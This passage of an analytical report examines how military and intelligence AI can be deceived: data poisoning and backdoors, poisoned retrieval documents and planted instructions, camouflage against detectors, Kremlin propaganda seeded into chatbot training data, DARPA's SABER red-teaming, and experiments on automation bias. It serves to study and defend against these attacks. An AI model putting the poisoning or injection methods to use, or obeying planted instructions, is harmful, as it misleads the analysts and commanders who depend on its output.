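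A rise of 4.8% is small compared with a backdoor that works almost every time, probably because false medical articles, unlike a made-up trigger phrase, compete with a lot of accurate writing on the same subject. If so, obscure subjects, such as who uses a particular grain warehouse, should be easier to corrupt than well-documented ones, such as anaesthesia. The medical study did not test this, but intelligence agencies have most reason to worry about attacks on obscure subjects.

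An attacker needs the same access as for a backdoor in pretraining, so secrecy gives the agency little protection here either. The agency also lacks a remedy that worked fairly well in medicine. Oermann's team built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about four in five of its warnings were right. Medicine has a large stock of settled facts to check against, but an agency checking how a building in enemy territory is currently used may have only the reports it is trying to verify.

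### Documents planted where a model looks things up

Some models look up documents before answering, a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Poisoning those documents is easier than poisoning a model's training text, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes the standard experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which Zou and colleagues (2025) wrote documents with two parts. One part was meant to make the search return the document for a given question, and the other to lead the model to the attacker's answer. With five such documents per question, the model gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

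Zou and colleagues tried the attack both with and without access to the inner workings of the search component. Either way, the attacker had to know each question in advance and write separate documents for it, so attacking a thousand questions would take about 5,000 documents. An attacker therefore can't corrupt the answers to everything an analyst might ask, but some questions are easy to predict, such as which unit occupies a certain barracks.

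A planted document can also contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns hospitals about this and says that, for tools already in use, it is often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. Its example is a clinical note, which a hospital's system has to read to be useful.

Intelligence agencies are in the same position, but to a greater degree, because they fill their databases with things their adversaries wrote, including intercepted messages, captured papers and social media posts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that the US command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024, and that the number has since grown. One of Maven's language-model tools lets users analyse documents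 they upload. A foreign service would need an intruder or an insider to write directly into a classified database, but a forged order left in an abandoned command post could enter a system like Maven through proper channels.

The 90% figure may not hold there. The forger can't see which other documents the search returns or whether the analysts' software weights some sources more heavily, and gets no feedback for improving the forgery. Analysts also have long experience with planted papers. But while an analyst who reads five forged reports one by one might notice that they use the same odd phrase, a model that condenses them into one paragraph can remove that clue.

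### Hiding from a detector

An adversary deceives a camera by changing the scene rather than the software. Much of the research on this is done in laboratories, where experimenters control the lighting, the distance and often the model. The *SABER* page of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, introduces a programme to attack military AI in field exercises. It says that researchers have confirmed the risk from printed patches in principle, but usually tested such attacks with "relatively pristine control compared to what might be expected on a battlefield".

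A pattern printed on a vehicle may also have to fool more than one kind of sensor. The ground vehicle in DARPA's exercises has colour cameras and lidar, which measures shape with laser pulses, and the aircraft has a colour camera and a thermal one. Paint that confuses a colour camera doesn't change a tank's shape and has little effect on its heat. If the detector is classified, a foreign army would normally have to design the pattern against a substitute model, which makes success less certain.

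DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a detector to warn a squad when people approached it in a city. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts a trial of the detector from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), for which Scharre interviewed the DARPA official Phil Root. For six days, a squad of US Marines walked around in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh, Root challenged them to touch the detector's robot without being noticed. The detector caught none of the eight Marines who took part. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two approached under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling the whole way. One held a fir tree in front of himself.

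The detector had learned to recognize people walking, and the Marines deliberately caused a distribution shift by moving in other ways. They didn't need to know how the software worked, so keeping it secret would not have stopped them. Their one advantage over a real enemy was a good idea of what the detector had trained on.

The trial lasted one day and involved eight people. A detector with a 30% chance of catching each intruder would miss eight in a row about 6% of the time, and since some of the Marines went in pairs, there were fewer than eight independent attempts. The trial therefore shows that the detector was poor, but not how poor. It is also weak evidence about present-day equipment. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and models trained on far more varied images would probably recognise a person doing a somersault. Scharre's more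 general point was that people in an adversarial setting will keep changing their behaviour, and there is no reason to think that is out of date.

### How accurately Maven recognises objects

The effect of deception on a real system depends on how well the system works when nobody is trying to deceive it. The public figures for Project Maven are few and old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the project's first algorithm reached about 80% accuracy in sorting drone footage into people, vehicles and types of building. According to Pentagon figures that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Its training data came disproportionately from deserts, and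 it did worse in other terrain.

The drop from 80% to 60% doesn't mean that Maven got worse, since telling a person from a vehicle is easier than many later tasks. The 2024 figures also don't settle whether people or machines should do the work. Suppose that, of 100 tanks in some footage, Maven finds 60 and an analyst who watches everything finds 84. If the analyst checks only what Maven has marked, and recognises 84% of those tanks, together they find about 50, or nearer 60 if Maven mostly marks the tanks that are easy to recognise. But no analyst watches everything. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Without Maven, most of the footage would often go unwatched.

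These figures also leave out false alarms, so they don't show what share of the objects that Maven marked as tanks really were tanks.

If weather or terrain can cut a detector's success rate from 60% to 30%, an army may mistake a further loss from camouflage for an effect of those conditions. To tell the difference, it would need to know how well the detector normally performs in that district, at that time of year and from that height.

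Newer accuracy figures are hard to find. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, writes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the system identifies objects "with high accuracy", but gives no figure. CSIS describes a dramatic improvement since 2024, but it gives measures only of speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. Neither figure measures the share of targets that Maven identified correctly.

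Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, is more confident. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) calls computer vision a mature technology that institutions have been too slow to adopt, and complains that analysts treat its output as advisory even where it outperforms them. But Pierson allows that targeting is harder. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, whereas a targeting officer may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Labelled images for such distinctions are hard to obtain and keep current.

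Pierson also notes that the secrecy that stops an adversary from studying a detector slows its owner's response. Classification rules often keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model, and approval procedures can prevent changes to a model once it has passed. An opponent who finds a disguise that works may therefore be able to use it for months.

### From the laboratory to field exercises

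A laboratory attack shows that a weakness exists and that a certain kind of access is enough to exploit it. It does not show how likely a particular enemy is to succeed against a system in the field. The laboratory success rate could be too high, because the experimenter knew the model, chose the viewing angle and faced no other sensor or suspicious operator. It could also be too low, because experimenters usually try one attack at a time. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, says that researchers know many separate ways to attack AI but have not fully explored how an enemy might combine them. For instance, a hacker might blind a thermal camera while a painted pattern fools the other camera.

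DARPA's SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to get better figures. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft of types that US forces could deploy within one to three years. DARPA says it started the program because nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, which left the risks "largely unknown".

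DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out the plan for the exercises, which each last at least a week. The organisers will give the red team four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, to measure directly how much an attacker's success depends on inside information. The attackers must find their own way in, for example by hacking a sensor or placing a printed patch where the vehicle will pass. They must deal with several sensors at once, and the organisers will record how much computing power they use and experiment with how stealthy their attacks are. DARPA will judge the attacks partly by whether they degrade the decisions of the person supervising the machine, an effect rarely measured in laboratory studies of image classifiers.

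The exercises will also include poisoned data. One prospective bidder asked whether the defenders would be sure to retrain their model on data the red team had corrupted. DARPA did not guarantee this, but promised to test poisoned data pipelines. That uncertainty makes the exercises more realistic than most published poisoning experiments, in which the researchers put the bad data into the training set themselves. DARPA also notes that an attacker might be able to poison a model by physical or electronic means, without hacking anything. For instance, an opponent could stage scenes in front of cameras whose footage will later become training data.

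The work is at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If Kitware's contract runs its full term, it will end around spring 2028.

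Outsiders may learn little from SABER, because it is classified at the Secret level and its researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. DARPA also told bidders that SABER would not cover large language models, so its exercises will not show whether 250 documents planted on the web, or five in a database, could mislead the software that now summarises intelligence for US commanders.

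## Data manipulation recorded in war and politics

Armies and propagandists already feed false data to machines, though it is often unclear how well this works. In this section, we call a case confirmed if a government or independent investigators have published evidence that outsiders can check. We call it reported if someone with inside knowledge has described it, and inferred if it follows from other evidence but nobody has observed it directly.

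### False positions, decoys and doctored pictures

In June 2021, ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen sailing from Odesa almost to the entrance of Sevastopol, Russia's naval base in Crimea. Live webcams confirmed that both ships were still in port in Odesa. Ships broadcast their own positions by radio, and tracking websites collect the broadcasts from many receivers, so a well-formed false message can create a convincing track. Nobody has shown who made these tracks, so Russian responsibility is only an inference.

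OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing, the broadcast of false satellite-navigation signals, affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that August, many of them near the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. The spoofing is confirmed, because some receivers placed airliners at Beirut airport while they were flying over the Mediterranean. These cases show that false data reached receivers, but not what any decision support system did with it.

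How well decoys work is harder to assess, because the side that uses them usually supplies the figures. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, but Ukraine had an obvious interest in reporting success.

The evidence on camouflage is of the same quality. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company whose semi-autonomous drones fly at the front. According to Air Force Times, he said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. A human operator makes the final decision to strike. Matviyuk gave no number of flights and no comparison with human pilots, so the figure is best treated as a practitioner's rough estimate.

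Camouflage may not have caused some of those misses. Air Force Times also describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 but assigned its answers 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

Governments have also published misleading satellite pictures. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, the Russian defence ministry released images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers away from their usual place that day. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, bought a commercial image of one site from the same day. The ground in it did not match the ministry's picture, which looked like images taken weeks earlier. A real picture can therefore mislead if it is given the wrong date, and image generators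 now make it easy to fabricate one. Analysts can check for both by comparing the picture with another of the same place and time from an independent satellite, but until one is available they may have little evidence to judge by.

### How propaganda reaches language models

Propagandists can also write for machines. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram posts in dozens of languages. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) recounts that the French agency Viginum exposed the network in 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company in 2025 for running it.

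There is a fairly strong inference that the Moscow-based network aims to influence AI systems. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Few publishers would produce so much for so few readers. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a round table there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", though he was also promoting his own work.

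Text on such sites can reach a chatbot through web search or training data. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so the text only has to rank well in the search results, and Viginum found that the network optimises its pages for this. Many developers also train their models on Common Crawl, a public archive that uses a program to copy web pages. The network's English-language site gives such programs a directory of its pages, which makes the pages quick to collect. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive held 37 of that site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

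The archive is confirmed to contain those pages, but it is not confirmed that they affected any model. DFRLab could not test this directly because the large open model it used, a version of Meta's Llama, had learned only from text up to December 2023. It tested older propaganda instead. Given the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian site, Reliable Russian News, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A pro-Chinese network failed to get its text into the archive because its pages load the text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run. DFRLab concludes that such efforts vary greatly in effect, often by chance.

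Even the RT result is limited evidence, because a model that can reproduce an article from its first sentence has memorised it but may still contradict the article's claims when a user asks about them. DFRLab also cites the 250-document backdoor of Souly and colleagues, but that backdoor used a made-up trigger phrase, while propaganda about Ukraine usually has to compete with a great deal of other writing on the subject.

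There is better evidence from China that propaganda in training data changes a model's answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for text that matched media scripted or curated by the state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total, and the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then further trained an open 13-billion-parameter model on such media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

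The training data of commercial models are secret, so the influence on them has only been inferred. Waight and colleagues found that people rated the models' Chinese answers about China's leaders and institutions as more favourable than their English ones in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers were also more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom. These correlations could have other causes, such as real differences in what people write in each language. China also would not have needed to target AI developers, because a state that controls most of what appears in its language can influence models as a by-product of influencing its citizens.

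A more deliberate campaign may be under way in German. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* reports that Bloomberg obtained leaked papers in which a Kremlin-linked unit described creating 200,000 German web pages to manipulate the sources that AI uses. A description of creating pages does not show whether any chatbot used them.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots in March 2025. Its staff took 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and asked each chatbot about them in three ways: innocently, as if the claim were true, and as a user trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of responses, rebutted them in 48.22%, and gave no useful answer in the rest. Of the 450 responses, 56 linked directly to the network's false stories.

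*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's misinformation journal, disputes both the rate and its cause. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In the paper's own test of four chatbots in April 2025, 5% of answers supported a false claim and 8% cited the network, mostly with a warning or alongside conflicting reports. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories. The paper attributes the problem to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists.

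That explanation does not rule out manipulation. Someone who invents an event also creates a subject that no reliable outlet has covered, and can then supply the only articles about it. According to the study, people may create data voids artificially. Its 416 answers also came from only 13 prompts, each repeated 32 times, so a different 13 could have given a quite different rate.

Four audits from 2026 tested how AI chatbots handle propaganda. Miller's *AI Manipulation* describes how the British think tank Demos tested them with claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian front group. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that 31% of the answers in that test used the group's claims without mentioning where they came from, while 52% rebutted them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, covered Chinese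 and Iranian claims as well as Russian ones. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that monitors disinformation, deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro summarised the largest audit in December in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). They generated their questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

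| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, three styles of prompt | 450 from 10 chatbots | 34% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, described by Miller, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian front group | 3,000 from 5 models | 16.6% supported the claim |
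| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 state-backed claims | 180 from 6 chatbots | About 25% failed to rebut the claim clearly |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from 2 models | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

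Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions and the definition of failure. NewsGuard counted a false claim as misinformation even if the chatbot added a caution, while *LLMs grooming or data voids?* counted only answers that confirmed it. GDI's 70% includes answers that named the Russian defence ministry as the source and warned that its statement was unverified. Among the answers that repeated the claim, Mistral's model presented it as true in 48% and Anthropic's Claude in 28%, or roughly 34% and 20% of all their answers.

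Greene and Shapiro provide the best estimate for general use, because they asked far more questions and did not choose them by hand. Their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticises earlier audits for using few questions, not making clear how they were built, and neglecting the uncertainty in models' answers. The rate they found was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine, and more than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it. NPR also found that chatbots failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results, although the AI summaries above those results failed more often. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot are therefore probably no worse off.

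Intelligence analysts, however, ask unusual questions. They may want to know who holds a particular village, which is close to what GDI asked. Its researchers asked Mistral's model the same question about the Ukrainian village of Volnoye eight times. Some answers falsely said that Russia had taken it, and others said there was no evidence of this. An analyst who asked once would not have seen the disagreement. An intelligence agency may have secret reports that supply the missing information, but where it doesn't, GDI's rates are a better guide than the average across thousands of public questions.

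Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network's domains from a multilingual model's training data, but the network keeps adding new domains and copies its stories from elsewhere. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers for which the search returned any of them fell from 30 in 34 to 1 in 34. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the test could have missed a modest effect.

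### The case that poisoning is a strategic threat

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), argues that the same weakness connects failures as different as a chatbot repeating a false story about Ukraine and a targeting system missing a brigade. The weakness is that governments and armed forces increasingly depend on data and models that they do not fully control. Someone who poisons data may not need to break into a protected system, as an ordinary hacker does, or reach an audience, as an ordinary propagandist does, because the target's own staff or suppliers will collect the material and build it into their tools.

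Hershkovitz thinks this gives the attacker several advantages. One corrupted source can affect many models, and the people who check those models may consult the same source and make the same mistake. A manipulation can also stay inactive until a crisis, leaving the defender unsure which systems to trust. Above all, planting false data can take few resources, while finding it in a huge collection and repairing a trained model takes many. Hershkovitz therefore calls poisoning a "major strategic vulnerability" and advises agencies to assume some will occur.

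Bresnick and Probasco, writing in Lawfare in November 2026, likewise see data corruption as a possible military strategy that could have profound implications for civilian uses of data. They mention reports that Iran recently used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. If so, more than one side could use the strategy. A country that relies on foreign commercial models for targeting also relies on what those models learned from the public web, where its enemies can publish as easily as anyone else.

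Hershkovitz illustrates the problem with four cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the Pravda network, the vulnerability of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, and a study of a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. None involves a military model in service, and the last two were researchers' demonstrations. The real incidents in NIST's taxonomy are also civilian. These sources include no confirmed poisoning of a military model in the field, so the idea that it happens is an inference from civilian cases and experiments.

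### Reasons for doubt

The first obstacle to manipulating military training data is access. A model that detects tanks is trained mainly on military images, and a foreign service would need an insider or a successful break-in to alter them. Commercial language models are more exposed because anyone can publish a web page that may end up in their training data.

The attacker would also struggle to learn whether the operation had worked. After planting documents, an army may wait a year for the next model and still see no sign of an effect. A commander would take a considerable risk by basing an offensive on such a weapon. The planted text may also enter the attacker's own models if they are trained on the same public web.

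Methods cheaper than data poisoning often give quicker results. During the Vietnam War, the United States scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and used computers to find North Vietnamese supply routes from their signals. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the expensive project mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". An army can hide a vehicle under netting without knowing anything about the enemy's software, and can fly a drone overhead to check how well the netting works. But somebody has to hide every vehicle, whereas one poisoned model could in principle miss a whole class of them. Poisoning therefore makes most sense for a state that can prepare years ahead, doesn't need a result on a given day and has other weapons if it fails.

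### What silence can show

The lack of a confirmed military case is weak evidence that none has happened. A state that had poisoned an enemy's model would keep quiet so that the enemy went on using it. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, urges the United States to poison adversaries' AI through covert action, which a government plans so that it need not acknowledge its role. The victim would also have reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would tell the attacker that the operation had worked. If the backdoor was well made, the victim might not know about it.

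If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already poisoned an enemy's military model, and such an operation would stay secret nine times in ten, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 18%. But silence isn't evidence for poisoning either, and treating it as a sign of the attacker's skill would make the claim impossible to refute. Boasts call for similar caution. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

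Secrecy also distorts the comparison with older tricks. Outsiders can often confirm decoys and spoofing, because a wooden decoy launcher leaves splinters and a webcam can show that a ship's reported track is false. A poisoned model may leave no evidence that anyone outside a classified network can examine. Decoys and spoofing would therefore dominate the public record even if states were poisoning military models fairly often.

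## Experiments on people who act on AI output

A decision support system that has learned from poisoned data, or mistaken plywood for a missile launcher, does harm only if a person acts on its output. Researchers have tested how readily people do so, usually by giving them a task, an adviser that is sometimes wrong, and a chance to change their minds. People can rely too much on a machine's advice (automation bias) or reject it even when it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). To identify either mistake, an experimenter has to know how often the machine and the person are right, which several of the best-known studies didn't measure.

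### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more without it. In most of these ten, an adviser gave its answer after they had given theirs, and they could switch to it. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

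People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. Random advice on a question with two possible answers contradicts the first answer about half the time, so people probably changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds in which the advice disagreed with them.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. After AI advice, people with the least background switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The differences are modest, and few people were near the top of the scale; only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

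A bigger difficulty is that switching can be the right choice. During practice the participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing should follow any advice that might be more accurate. Better evidence that knowledge of AI helps comes from the people who did badly in practice. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches on an algorithm's advice that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

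The adviser's description also affected how often people followed the advice. They followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they followed an algorithm still in testing more often than a human still in training.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail.

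| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. Its 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages are about twice those in the second row because they exclude rounds in which the advice was right.

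Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the difference to training. The experiment can't establish this, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because it didn't assign some cadets to training and others to none. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and the 45% who volunteered to complete the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, may have been more conscientious than the rest. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, and by then many people had seen chatbots make mistakes. Background in AI did not predict errors once the analysis controlled for being a cadet. Military training could have protected these cadets from errors, but so could the academy's selection of applicants or greater effort on a survey that took a median of 12 minutes.

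The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested, whereas the description made little difference to the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of good judgement. But the description didn't affect how often the advice was right, so a supplier who exaggerated a system's testing might mislead the cadets more than the civilians.

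Both groups appear in the last row of the table to have rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, probably because of how the rounds were counted. The totals of 1,592 and 516 match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of these. If 45% of all rounds were rejections of correct advice, people must have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure more likely includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer and there was nothing to switch. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often, but it provides little evidence about whether they rejected too much correct advice.

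It also missed errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an analyst might overlook a family in a building because the software did not mark anyone there.

### Advice that people can and cannot check

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people a task in which they could not check a robot's advice. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a mark indicating enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark. The participant said which mark it had carried, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had first shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot's opinions were random,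 but it told participants only that it could make mistakes.

When the robot disagreed, 135 students changed 58% of their identifications, and 423 American adults in an online version changed 67%. In these rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online group's fell from 65% to 41%. When the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Having the robot in the room rather than on a screen made no difference to people's decisions, and a machine that showed its answers in a text box was almost as persuasive as one with a face and a voice.

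These people weren't necessarily foolish to switch, because someone who expects to be right 65% of the time and believes a purpose-built machine is right 80% of the time should follow the machine. Their mistake was assuming that a machine they knew nothing about was good at the task, and the online group did rate the robot as more capable than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues had no group that received random advice from a human, so the experiments don't show whether people would have trusted a stranger any less. The participants were students and members of the public, and the task was nothing like real target identification.

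An experiment for the Australian Army in 2024 had nearly the opposite result. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked 54 trainee officers to play a gunner protecting colleagues at a distance. In each 20-second video, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. Some videos had a text label like those that image-recognition software adds, and half the labels were wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on decisions to shoot. The researchers suspected that the videos were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees, but the labels still had no significant effect. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first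 mistake.

The trainees' own judgment of what they saw was also unreliable. The researchers estimated that trainees facing a person in military clothing chose correctly 94% of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the person held an oddly shaped camera, one of the harmless objects. The other 68% of the time, they shot the person holding the camera. These estimates are for videos with wrong labels, but correct labels made no measurable difference. Ignoring the labels made sense because they were wrong half the time, but ignoring software that was right 95% of the time would get people killed.

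Both groups had an AI adviser that was no better than chance. The Australians could look at the object and see the software fail, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and never learned who was right. The two groups differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the aircraft experiment, in which people who had done well in practice switched less. If the pattern holds in real work, an analyst watching a clear drone video will often resist a wrong label. An analyst reading a risk score computed from thousands of phone records is more like Holbrook's participants, because the analyst has nothing to look at that would show the score is wrong.

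### A replica of a real targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports the experiments closest to actual military work. They built a detailed replica of a decision support system used in targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. He reports no sign of automation bias, but warns against relying too much on one study.

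This is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But preferring a human source is a mistake only if the machine's targets are at least as good, and approval rates alone can't show that. Reluctance to strike targets proposed by a machine may also sometimes save civilians. The same reluctance to trust software would lead to deaths if a crew dismissed a correct warning that a target was civilian. According to Kahn and colleagues, the software gave such a warning before the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Trusting software too much can be just as deadly. Horowitz and Kahn point to the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, in which crews relied on faulty automated identification.

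Most experiments last less than an hour, so they can't show how people respond to a machine they know well. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a command exercise with either a robot adviser or a human one. The cadets then chose among five trade-offs between soldiers' and civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of those with a robot changed their choice, as did 48% of those with a human. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice did so again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

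The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes are neither bias nor aversion. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between advisers. Still, it suggests that some apparent deference to AI is deference to advice in general, and that whoever speaks last has an advantage.

### What officers say about trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has surveyed officers on what makes them trust military AI. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment at the Army and Naval War Colleges, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024). He presented officers with hypothetical systems that varied at random in nine features, including what the system is used for and who oversees it, to find out which features changed their answers. Lushenko writes that service members doubted the merits of working with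 AI in a war against a comparably strong enemy. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how it was regulated. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a similar mix of technical, operational and oversight concerns about AI that advises on strategy.

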